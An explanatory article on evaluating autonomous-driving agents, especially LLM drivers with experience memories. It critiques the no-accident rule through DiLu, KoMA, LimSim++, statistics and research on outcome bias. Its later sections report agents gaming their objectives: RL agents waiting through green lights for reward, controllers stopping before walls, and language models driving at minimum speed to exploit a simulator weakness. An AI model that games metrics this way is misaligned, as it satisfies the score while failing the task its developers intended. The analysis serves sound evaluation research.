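# Judging Autonomous Driving by the Absence of Accidents, and Better Measures

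## How a driving agent decides which experiences to keep

In an autonomous vehicle, software rather than a person decides when to brake, speed up or steer. Engineers have usually built that software as a chain of modules (for perceiving the road, predicting what others will do, planning a path and controlling the car) or trained neural networks on large collections of recorded driving. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make these decisions. The model reads a written description of the traffic and picks the next manoeuvre. Some of these driving agents learn by storing past situations and the choices they made, then looking up the most similar ones in a new situation.

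Agents of this kind commonly keep experiences from drives that ended without an accident. This rule is easy to apply, but a lot of bad driving doesn't end in an accident. Researchers have developed other measures: how close the car came to a collision, how it behaved when it hit nothing, scores that combine several qualities, accident rates over many miles, and simulations of the choices the driver did not make.

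Papers use different terms for much the same parts. A *scenario-choice pair* is a stored description of a driving situation and the agent's decision in it, usually with the reasoning behind that decision. The *experience memory* stores these pairs. An *acceptance rule* is the test a new pair must pass before it enters the memory. One such rule, the *no-accident rule*, admits a pair if the drive it came from ended without a collision. A *session* is one continuous drive, made up of many decisions.

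### Driving by text

Most of these agents have driven only in simulation. A popular simulator is Highway-env, which Edouard Leurent released as open source in 2018. It models a motorway where built-in driver models control the other vehicles, and the user sets the number of lanes and the density of traffic. The language model controls one car, called the ego vehicle.

The model usually receives a text description of the road instead of an image. A small program reads the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles from the simulator and puts them into sentences, for example that the ego vehicle is travelling at 16.02 metres per second and car 368 is ahead of it in the same lane at 16.29. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a number that stands for one of five actions: accelerate, keep speed, decelerate, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. The simulator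 carries out the action and advances by one second, and the model then receives a new description. This is a closed-loop test because the agent's decisions change what happens next. An open-loop test only compares the agent's output with a recording, so the agent's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces later.

### DiLu and the no-accident rule

The clearest case of the no-accident rule is *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2024), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its agent starts with five pairs written by hand, which the team compares to driving school, and adds more from its own sessions.

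At every decision, DiLu turns the description of the scene into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. It then copies the stored experiences with the closest vectors, typically three or five, from its memory into the prompt as worked examples. The prompt also contains fixed instructions and a driving intention, by default "to drive safely and avoid collisions". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, then reasons step by step and chooses an action. The examples can conflict. In one published prompt, the recommended action is to keep speed in two of the three examples and to slow down in the third.

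A full session lasts 30 decisions, one per simulated second. If a session ends "without any collisions or hazardous incidents", DiLu samples several key decisions and stores them with their reasoning, unchanged and unreviewed. If a session ends in a crash, DiLu sends the scene, the original reasoning and the decision that went wrong to a stronger model, GPT-4. It asks GPT-4 to identify the error, write corrected reasoning with a new decision, and suggest how to avoid the same mistake. DiLu then stores the corrected version in its memory.

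*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same paper, gives an example of such a correction. The ego vehicle was travelling at 19.34 metres per second and closing slowly on the car in front. Car 408, in the lane to the right, was 0.34 metres further along the road and travelling at 17.82 metres per second. GPT-3.5 rated this distance as appropriate and chose to change lanes to the right, and the ego vehicle hit car 408. GPT-4 divided the 0.34-metre gap by the speed difference of 1.52 metres per second, got a time to collision of 0.22 seconds, and replaced the lane change with "decelerate". The new decision is surely better, but the arithmetic behind it is odd because it treats car 408 as a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The two cars were side by side, so a lane change would have caused a crash at almost any relative speed. Wen and colleagues describe no step that replays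 the scene in the simulator to check whether the corrected decision works.

Decisions from successful sessions get even less scrutiny. In another example from the preprint, the model's output states that a gap of 29.55 metres is larger than its preferred following distance of 30 metres, and that it can therefore keep its speed. It then moves to the right-hand lane. The lane change may have been a good decision, but a rule that checks only how the session ended cannot catch the error, and such text can enter the memory as an example of sound reasoning.

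As far as anyone could reproduce it from the paper, DiLu's acceptance rule is that no accident occurred. The rule as stated is stricter, since it also excludes hazardous incidents, but Wen and colleagues give no measurable definition of "hazardous", such as a minimum gap or a limit on braking. Their only example of a hazardous situation is a collision with another vehicle. They also don't say how the software picks the "key" decisions out of a successful session. In the experiments, success means 30 decisions without a collision. An appendix adds that the car should travel "at a reasonable speed", but gives no number.

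### What the experiments showed

GPT-3.5 completed none of its sessions when the prompt held no stored examples, and its median run lasted fewer than five decisions before a crash. With 40 pairs in memory, the median rose to 25 or more decisions, whether the prompt held one, three or five of them. Wen and colleagues then compared DiLu with GRAD, a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Both learned on a four-lane motorway, where DiLu, with 40 stored pairs, finished 70% of its sessions without a collision, against 69% for GRAD after 600,000 training episodes. The figures were 65% and 47% on five lanes with denser traffic, and 35% and 10% in the densest traffic.

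These numbers come from a language model that is now several generations old and are mainly of historical interest. Each setting had only ten test scenarios, so the one-point lead on the four-lane road is not meaningful. Figures such as 65% and 35% cannot come from ten single runs, which suggests that the scenarios were run more than once, though the paper does not describe this. It is also unclear whether the 600,000 figure refers to episodes, as in the main text, or to "action steps", as in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' preprint. At 30 steps to a full session, 600,000 steps would be about 20,000 complete drives.

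Another problem with the comparison is that the test matched DiLu's goal more closely than GRAD's. DiLu's default instruction was to avoid collisions, and the test counted collisions and ignored speed. GRAD earned 0.2 points for each step it survived and up to 0.8 more for driving fast, and the published description includes no separate penalty for a crash. Wen and colleagues observe that many of GRAD's failures came from braking too late behind another car, which they attribute to a lack of human-like driving knowledge. A reward that gives up to four times as many points for speed as for survival could also cause late braking.

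DiLu also uses nearly the same criterion to decide what to remember and to measure whether remembering helped. The *collision-free rate*, the share of sessions that end without a collision, can therefore rise while the stored decisions get worse in a way that neither the storage rule nor the test measures.

### Acceptance rules in other memory-based drivers

Several of the researchers who worked on DiLu had earlier used an alternative to the no-accident rule. The design in *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) stored only decisions that "deviate from the experts", together with the proper decision. The expert could be a developer who judged the model's choice or a record of what a human driver had done. In one example, two cars meet in a narrow lane, and GPT-3.5 advised the ego vehicle to stop and wait. The expert pointed out that there was room to pass and that a human would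 keep moving and edge to the left, and the memory recorded that advice. Stopping would not have caused a crash, so the no-accident rule would not have marked it as a mistake.

The same paper shows how much a success rate depends on how the test is set up. Without any stored examples, GPT-3.5 passed more than 60% of its Highway-env runs, whereas DiLu without memory passed none. The most likely reason is that Fu and colleagues gave the model software tools that checked whether each manoeuvre was safe, while DiLu's descriptions contain only positions, speeds and accelerations.

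Several later systems keep DiLu's general plan but change the test for which experiences enter the memory. *LimSim++* (Fu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) provides a platform for testing language-model drivers at intersections, roundabouts and ramps. In *KoMA* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), several agents share one memory while merging onto a motorway. *AGENTSCODRIVER* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses communication between vehicles. LeapAD, described in *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (Mei, Ma and colleagues), pairs a slow, capable model with a small, fast one on simulated town streets.

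| System | What enters the memory uncorrected | What prompts a correction | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | Sampled decisions from a session without collisions or "hazardous incidents" | A crash | 30 decisions without a collision |
| LimSim++ | Decisions with high scores | A low score | Arrival within 80 seconds, with no collision and no driving in the wrong lane |
| KoMA | Decisions with high scores | A low score, a sudden drop in score, or a collision | A safe merge before the ramp ends |
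| AgentsCoDriver | Decisions, with a score from a second language model | An adverse judgement by that model | 30 decisions without a collision by any controlled car |
| LeapAD | Decisions by GPT-4, minus some from low-scoring routes | Any accident | Share of the route completed, reduced by penalties |

Jiang and colleagues give the most explicit reasons for abandoning the no-accident rule. They argue that a system which reflects only after a collision will often misidentify the decision that caused it, since the critical error may come many steps before the crash. They also argue that a driver who gives up all efficiency for safety is of no practical use. KoMA therefore scores every decision from 0 to 10 on safety and again on efficiency. The safety score is based on *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. A TTC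 above 3 seconds scores 10, a TTC below 1.5 seconds scores 0, and the score rises linearly between the two. A car that at least matches the average speed of the surrounding traffic scores 10 for efficiency. Slower cars get a proportional share according to the paper's text, but zero according to its printed formula. The paper's sample scores, such as 8.9 and 6.3, match the text.

It is hard to say whether this makes for a better memory. After 40 rounds of training, KoMA succeeded in 14 of the 20 test scenarios (70%), and the version that the paper labels DiLu succeeded in 10 (50%). But Jiang and colleagues present the comparison as a test of KoMA's planning module, so the difference cannot count as evidence for its acceptance rule.

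LimSim++ goes further and folds several qualities into one number:

$$\text{score} = Q \times 0.6^{c} \times 0.7^{s} \times p^{v}$$

Here $Q$ is a weighted sum of ratings for comfort, efficiency and safety. The exponents $c$, $s$ and $v$ count the collisions, signal violations and speeding violations in the drive, and each one multiplies the score by a penalty factor. Fu and colleagues set this factor to 0.6 for a collision and 0.7 for a signal violation. The speeding factor $p$ is milder and depends on the number of decisions in the drive. Decisions with high scores go straight into the memory, but Fu and colleagues don't give the threshold. They also acknowledge that the score can miss a bad decision when a later one corrects it in time.

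The published test of the LimSim++ memory did not use this rule. Instead, Fu and colleagues had human experts correct the agent's mistakes and stored ten of the results. The success rate rose from 50% to 100%, which suggests that good examples help, but the test did not show whether the score could have found them without human help.

AgentsCoDriver leaves the judgement to other language models. An evaluator scores each decision, and a reflector writes down what the driver should learn from it. Hu and colleagues compared prompts containing five reviewed memories with prompts containing five unreviewed ones. The average run lasted 17.5 decisions before a collision with reviewed memories and 9.5 with unreviewed ones. Some kind of review therefore seems to help, though ten runs per condition is a small sample. The test again uses DiLu's measure of 30 decisions without a collision, so any other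 strengths the evaluator may notice in the driving improve the result only if they also prevent a collision within half a minute.

LeapAD comes closest to storing decisions without testing them first. While GPT-4 drives, the system automatically collects its decisions, 9,000 by default, on the assumption that they are of high quality. That assumption is fair but generous, since GPT-4 earned a driving score of 81 out of 100 on the test routes. Mei and colleagues report removing several poor samples from low-scoring routes but do not give the cut-off. When the small model later drives and has an accident, GPT-4 examines the moments before it and supplies corrected decisions. Only an accident triggers this review, so poor driving that does not cause one goes uncorrected. The stored decisions also serve as training data for the small model, so they shape its behaviour even when it retrieves none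 of them.

### The same criterion outside these memories

Research on human driving can also treat a choice as right because it ended well. Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025), in *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, used dashcam recordings of 1,000 dangerous events on real roads. They labelled each recording with the manoeuvre the driver used to escape, such as emergency braking or a swerve to the left. They then built a store of cases from a few of these events and tested language models using the drivers' manoeuvres as the right answers. A manoeuvre therefore counted as right because it worked, although another might have worked with more room to spare.

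Safety testing relies on the criterion even more exclusively. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains a monitor to warn of impending collisions in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It defines a simulated scenario as unsafe if the car Apollo is driving collides in any frame, and as safe otherwise. A single moment counts as unsafe only if a collision follows within three seconds. Of the 100 highway scenarios in the test set, 25 contained a collision, so the other 75 counted as safe, including any in which the car narrowly missed another.

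The evaluation therefore records a false alarm if the monitor raises a warning during a *near miss*, an interaction that came close to a collision but did not become one. Cheng and colleagues also tested a simple monitor based on time to collision. On the highway scenarios, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, it recognised none of the moments that led to a crash. Some of that failure probably reflects real weaknesses of the measure, but some may come from the labels, because counting warnings in near misses as false alarms means the threshold has to be set so that the monitor warns less often.

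### The case for the rule

The no-accident rule persists despite many alternatives, and for good reasons. The check takes almost no extra work, because a simulator has to detect collisions anyway to end the session. The result is available as soon as the drive stops. AgentsCoDriver, by contrast, needs extra calls to a language model for its judgements, and designs that rely on experts need a person's time. Gan and colleagues checked all their scene descriptions by hand, which is feasible for 1,000 events but hardly feasible for an agent that produces a new decision every second.

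A collision is also harder to dispute than a safety margin, which researchers have to choose and which differs between papers. At a time to collision of 4 seconds, KoMA gives full marks for safety, while LimSim++, whose threshold is 5 seconds, gives 80%. At 1.4 seconds, KoMA gives nothing and LimSim++ gives 28%. Neither paper shows that its threshold leads the agent to keep better memories. Two laboratories that count collisions in the same simulator will get the same count, which makes their results easier to compare, and a developer cannot improve the figure by adjusting a weight.

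The criterion also has value in itself, because avoiding crashes is a driver's first requirement, and comfort or smooth progress would not make up for failing at it. For an agent that crashes within five seconds, as GPT-3.5 did without examples, a session of 30 decisions without a collision is useful evidence of what to imitate, and in DiLu's own tests, adding pairs from such sessions lengthened later drives. The rule is most useful with a poor driver, because crashes are then frequent enough to separate many of the bad sessions from the better ones. As the driver improves, more sessions pass, and the rule becomes less useful for choosing which of their decisions to keep in memory.

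## What one accident-free drive shows about the choices in it

We can measure the strength of the no-accident rule by treating it as a diagnostic test for bad choices, with a crash as the positive result. The test's value depends on how often bad choices lead to a crash, how often sound ones do, and how common bad choices were to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these numbers.

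### A weak test for bad choices

Suppose that 10% of an agent's choices are bad. A bad choice leads to a crash 2% of the time, and a sound one 0.1% of the time, through bad luck or another driver's mistake. These figures are invented, but a choice twenty times as dangerous as a sound one clearly doesn't belong in an experience memory. If the drive ends without an accident, the probability that the choice was bad is

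$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no crash})=\frac{0.10\times 0.98}{0.10\times 0.98+0.90\times 0.999}\approx 0.098$$

The rule has lowered the share of bad choices from 10% to 9.8%. Of 10,000 choices, 1,000 would be bad and 9,000 sound. Crashes would follow 20 of the bad choices and 9 of the sound ones. The other 9,971 would enter the memory, and 980 of them would be bad.

The test is weak because a clean drive is nearly as likely after a bad choice (98%) as after a sound one (99.9%). A crash is much stronger evidence because it is twenty times as likely after a bad choice, so it raises the probability that the choice was bad from 10% to 69%. DiLu's corrections, which follow crashes, therefore rest on stronger evidence than the decisions it stores from successful sessions. The test cannot detect a bad choice that adds no crash risk, such as crawling along an empty road.

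### How many clean drives would be enough

Repeating the test makes it stronger. Suppose a developer replays the same choice in the same situation many times and varies the other traffic so that the trials are independent. A choice with a crash risk of $p$ per trial has probability $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ trials without a crash. At a risk of 2%, that probability is 98% for one trial, 82% for ten and 4.9% for 149. The developer therefore needs 149 accident-free trials to rule out a crash risk of 2% or more at 95% confidence, which means that a choice with such a risk would complete all 149 without a crash less than 5% of the time.

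Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three. The largest risk that $n$ clean trials leave open is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$.

| Trials, all without a crash | Largest crash risk still open at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
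|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, a single clean drive rules out only choices that lead to a crash more than 95% of the time. The memory experiments of Wen and colleagues and the AgentsCoDriver tests used ten runs per setting, and a driver that completes all ten without an accident could still crash in about 26% of its runs.

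In the example, 39 clean trials would halve the share of bad choices to 5%, 125 would reduce it to 1%, and 149 would reduce it to about 0.6%. But a developer who rejected every choice that crashed even once in 149 trials would also reject 14% of the sound ones, because a 0.1% risk in each trial adds up.

The trials would also take a lot of computing time. DiLu needed 5 to 10 seconds for each decision, so a full session took two and a half to five minutes, and 149 sessions would have taken 6 to 12 hours for a single stored pair. Faster models would shorten this, and a trial does not have to last a full session. But the trials must be independent, so thirty decisions in one session do not count as thirty trials of the same choice. Repeating a simulation with the same random seed and the same actions does not help either, because it produces the same drive.

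### One verdict for thirty decisions

The example so far has given each choice its own drive, but DiLu counts one clean session in favour of every decision sampled from it. With the same rates as before and independent decisions, a full session of 30 decisions would contain three bad choices on average, and about 92% of sessions would end without a crash. The clean sessions would still contain an average of 2.95 bad choices, and more than 95% of them would contain at least one.

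Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem. When a result follows a long series of actions, it is hard to work out which of them produced it. Jiang and colleagues noted this difficulty for crashes, but it is just as serious in drives that go well, because a later decision can correct an earlier mistake. For example, the ego vehicle might move into a gap that is too short, brake hard a second later, and finish the session without a collision. If DiLu samples the lane change as a key decision, it stores that decision as a success. DiLu also stores and retrieves each decision separately, so a later prompt may contain the lane change without the braking that prevented the crash.

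Another driver can also correct a car's mistake, and simulated drivers may be unusually good at this. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed that turns recordings of real drives into interactive simulations. In its reactive mode, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths until something blocks the way, and then they brake. If the gap falls below 0.3 metres, they brake at 9 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. Their only reaction delay is the simulation's quarter-second step, whereas the simulated pedestrians and cyclists have an added delay. A car can therefore cut in recklessly and still finish the drive without an accident because the vehicle behind it brakes so hard and so quickly.

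Li and colleagues also measured how much the outcome of a drive depends on the surrounding traffic. When they replaced their traffic with three simple simulated cars, whether a collision occurred changed in 52% of episodes for one driving system and 45% for another. The replacement altered both the number of vehicles and their behaviour, so the result does not show how much each contributed. When the team reran the same episodes without changing anything, at least 5% of the outcomes still flipped.

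### Sound choices that end in a crash

Wen and colleagues take a collision to mean that the agent decided wrongly, but sometimes another driver caused it. In the example above, 9 of the 29 crashes followed sound choices. After such a crash, DiLu would ask GPT-4 to identify the error in a decision that contained none, and a language model asked to do this will probably find something to criticise. DiLu could then store an overcautious correction in its memory instead of the sound choice.

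The AETHER experiments show how common such crashes can be in a badly designed test. Li and colleagues tested four driving systems, which plan from camera images or laser scans instead of text, in 55 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each episode lasted up to 12 seconds. They ran every episode once with reactive traffic and once with log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. They blamed the ego vehicle for a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

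With log replay, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the driving system, and most of these collisions were not the ego vehicle's fault. Of the 200 not-at-fault collisions with other vehicles, 98% were rear-end collisions. Typically, the ego vehicle drove more slowly than the car that made the recording, and the vehicle behind kept to its recorded speed and ran into it.

The 98% is less striking than it looks, because the fault rule excuses little besides rear-end collisions. The braking data are more informative. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the two seconds before only 6% of these collisions, so abrupt braking does not explain most of them. The comparison with reactive traffic is stronger evidence still, because the number of episodes with a not-at-fault collision fell from 195 to 9, out of 656, when the vehicles behind could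 respond.

Episodes with an at-fault collision rose from 113 to 139. This increase could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents it as a finding that log replay under-counts collisions the ego vehicle causes.

A developer who applied the no-accident rule to the replayed episodes would have rejected many drives because other vehicles could not brake. This should happen less in DiLu's own sessions, where the Highway-env traffic reacts. But reactive traffic makes the rule more likely to accept careless driving, because the vehicles behind can brake in time to prevent a collision. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive vehicles behave like real drivers.

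The simulator can also cause collisions. AETHER generates the camera images and laser scans, and their quality drops as the ego vehicle strays from the recorded route. In reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened while the vehicle was close enough to that route for Li and colleagues to trust the images. They report the remaining collisions separately and do not attribute them to the driving system.

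### Outcome bias and near misses

People also judge decisions by their results, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose an operation for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the descriptions were otherwise identical. When the researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

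The result has held up in a much larger sample than the original twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

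In a medical case, participants may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description reveals. Baron and Hershey's third experiment avoided this by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Participants rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

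The bias also affects whom people trust with later decisions. This is the closest parallel to an experience memory. In the fourth experiment, participants predicted higher future competence for doctors whose patients had done well, even though Baron and Hershey had excluded the scores of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. In the fifth, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each of them would win $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards and then from an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had made the better decisions, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to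 switch to the ordinary one, while drawing a red card is a reason to stay.

Luck can have this effect even when there is obviously nothing to learn from it. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports experiments in which participants predicted coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. In three of the experiments, people who had guessed well in the first round chose riskier bets.

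Near misses are easy to misread because they look like successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define them as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager received similar ratings after a near miss and a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure.

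In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a lower sense of danger, and they found that people can feel safer without lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. In one comparison, described in their *Electronic Companion* (2008), both groups read the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. The extra paragraph made that group less cautious, although it should have served as a warning.

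Under the no-accident rule, near misses count as successes by design. A developer would need some measure of closeness to tell them apart.

### When a clean record is good evidence

Baron and Hershey describe situations in which it makes sense to judge a decision by its outcome. Someone who knows only that a decision ended badly can reasonably suspect that it was a bad one. The developer of a simulated driver usually knows more, because the simulator tracks the position and speed of every vehicle. Outcomes are also useful in a series of similar decisions, where each result adds to what the decision-maker knows about the odds, as when someone learns what is in an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it.

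A single clean drive can be enough evidence that a choice was good if a bad one would very probably have caused a crash. If bad choices led to a crash 50% of the time instead of 2%, the share of choices that are bad would fall from 10% before the drive to 5.3% after a clean one. If they led to a crash 90% of the time, the share would fall to 1.1%. Pulling out directly in front of a fast lorry may be this risky. The no-accident rule is therefore a reasonable way to filter out blunders that nearly always cause a crash before the session ends.

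DiLu crashed often enough for the outcome of a session to be informative, at least about the driver as a whole. On the four-lane road, it finished 70% of its sessions. A driver with that rate is twice as likely to have a clean session as one that finishes 35%, so even one clean session helps tell the two apart. A clean session is much weaker evidence about any single choice in it, because a 30% crash rate over 30 decisions is only about 1.2% per decision.

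Wen and colleagues tested whether decisions from successful sessions make useful examples. With 20 experiences in memory, the median run lasted 10 decisions. Adding 12 decisions from successful sessions raised the median to 24.5, and adding 6 corrected mistakes instead raised it to 21.5. This is evidence for storing successes, but the experiment had no control group with 12 decisions chosen at random or taken from sessions that crashed. The improvement may therefore have come from having more examples rather than from how they were chosen.

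Another of their tests suggests that good examples need not come from such a rule. The team filled a memory with 20 experiences from CitySim, a dataset of real vehicle movements. These also lengthened DiLu's drives, and they held up better in dense traffic than experiences from the simulator. Crashes are rare on real roads, so the examples' quality probably came from the human drivers rather than from filtering by outcome.

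When the risk per drive is low, a clean record is convincing only if it covers many drives. Fleet accident statistics get those numbers by pooling drives, but pooling works only if the driver and the conditions stay much the same. An agent that adds to its memory after every session becomes a slightly different driver each time, so its earlier clean sessions are weaker evidence of how it drives now.

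## How a driver can avoid accidents by barely driving

A long record without accidents is weak evidence of good driving if the car hardly moved. The simplest way to avoid a collision is to slow down, wait or stop, and a rule that counts only collisions treats all three as success. The American robotaxi company Waymo faced this problem when it designed a public competition to simulate the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around an autonomous vehicle in a test. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that a policy that never moves can bring the collision rate to zero. An entrant controls every road user in the scene, up to 128, so none can collide if they all stand still. The competition therefore scores entries on how closely nine measurements, including speed, acceleration and collisions, match recordings of real traffic.

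A single stationary car in moving traffic is less protected, because others can still hit it. But in many simulators the vehicles behind it brake, and under the fault rule in the AETHER experiments, a stationary car was never at fault.

Driving agents can end up close to this extreme in three ways. Training can push them towards it, their memory can fill with timid choices, or their developers can pick tests so easy or short that they require little driving.

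### Training that rewards waiting

Reinforcement learners are good at finding unwanted behaviour that scores well. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained an earlier driving agent called Roach in CARLA, a simulator of town streets. Roach is rewarded in part for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so the car gets this reward for standing still. Traffic lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, some versions of the agent learned to stay still through the green light and wait for the next red.

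The speed reward created this habit, and the risk of crashing reinforced it, since the car could avoid collisions by waiting. In many training runs, the agent eventually lost the habit, though traces remained. One fully trained version slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 once it had passed. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that it slowed to catch the next red light. When they trained the agent on larger batches of data, it got stuck not driving at all on many routes.

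Their own design gives points only for progress along the route, subtracts a penalty for crashing, and ends the episode at a collision. The penalty has to be small because a driver crashes often early in training, and a large one would make it lose points by driving. If the reward only penalized crashes, the driver could get the best score by staying parked.

*ReBound* (2026), which compares controllers for fast driving on walled courses, reports similar behaviour. On one simulated course, a controller that plans by simulating many possible actions collided less often than the paper's own method, but only because it stopped in front of walls. A cut-down version of the paper's method also crashed less often than one of its rivals, and it settled at a speed of 0.59 metres per second.

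In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built simulated drivers whose style a user can adjust, for example to make them slower or safer. In an early version, 76% of the adjusted vehicles were at or near a standstill, which made it seem to respond to the speed setting six times as strongly as the final version. The team then checked whether the safety setting also worked just by slowing or stopping vehicles, which they call a "slow-equals-safe confound". In the final version, vehicles with the safety setting turned up kept 97.9% of the speed in the original recordings, and the share at a standstill rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Anyone who reports a collision-free rate could easily run the same check.

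### A memory that keeps timid choices

An agent with an experience memory can become timid even if it is never rewarded for waiting. As an invented example, suppose that in some situation half of its choices are bold and half are timid, and that 30% of sessions with the bold choice end in a crash, against 2% with the timid one. Out of 100 sessions of each kind, the no-accident rule keeps 70 bold choices and 98 timid ones in memory. About 58% of the choices in memory are then timid, although only 50% of the agent's choices were. The rule would keep the same timid choices even if none of them had been necessary.

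Corrections can also bias the memory toward slow driving. DiLu reviews a decision only after a crash, and the obvious lesson of a crash is to slow down, as in the example where GPT-4 replaced a lane change with "decelerate". Driving too slowly doesn't trigger a review.

Researchers who study learning from experience call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, a name that *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) traces to work by Denrell and March in 2001. Someone who has a bad experience with an option tends to avoid it, so they don't find out if the experience was a fluke. After a good experience with a poor option, they keep trying it and learn that it is poor. The 2024 paper shows that the bias persists even if the person tries the option less often instead of giving it up.

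A driving agent might make a sound lane change and still crash because another driver swerved. If it then attempts fewer lane changes, it collects less of the evidence that would show the manoeuvre is sound. Needless braking also goes uncorrected, because the no-accident rule doesn't penalise it, so the agent can repeat it in every session.

The strength of this drift depends on the simulator. If bold choices rarely lead to a crash, the rule favours timid choices only slightly, and a memory built from a few bold sessions that went well can make the agent more aggressive.

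### Easy scenarios and short sessions

Developers can also raise the collision-free rate by shortening the test sessions, without changing the driver. If DiLu's crash risk on the four-lane road stayed at about 1.2% per decision, it would complete 89% of 10-second sessions without a collision, but only 49% of one-minute sessions.

The choice of road matters at least as much. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models as drivers in Highway-env, with 100 sessions per model on each road. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B avoided collisions in 87% of sessions on the standard motorway, 72% on a simplified version that runs faster on a computer, and 31% at a merge. Results from the standard motorway alone would make this driver look fairly competent.

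A driving program can sometimes score higher by stopping early. The CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, used to multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 points. If it stops after two kilometres, it scores 20 × 0.6², or 7.2 points. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) analyses this incentive and proposes a different formula. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes how the leaderboard has since changed its penalty to encourage drivers to finish.

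A simpler safeguard is to measure success separately from the absence of crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives separate percentages for agents that reached their destination, collided, left the road, or did none of these. The last category would include a car that stayed parked.

### Language models that prefer to slow down

Some language models drive timidly before learning anything from experience. In the experiments by Anvar and colleagues, Google's Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94% of sessions on the simplified motorway, more than any other driver in the study. It never changed lanes and averaged about 20.5 metres per second, on a speed scale that ran from 20 to 30. A reinforcement learner on the same road avoided collisions in 79% of sessions at about 26.4 metres per second.

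Anvar and colleagues gave both language models a few scenes in which a person would probably have acted differently. In one, the car was travelling at 22 metres per second, and the time to collision was 1 second in its own lane and the left lane but 4 seconds in the right lane. Moving right was the sensible choice, but both models slowed down. The team concludes that the models exploited a weakness of the simulator, in which a car at the lowest possible speed meets other vehicles less often.

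The prompt gave the models a target speed of around 30 metres per second, but it also told them to put safety first and that they could slow down when unsure. Anvar and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in saying that the models ignored an instruction to drive fast when it was safe. The reinforcement learner, which never saw this prompt, also became slower. With more training, its collision-free rate on the standard motorway rose from 63% to 89%, while its average speed fell from 28.3 to 26.8 metres per second.

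### Memory against a script that always slows down

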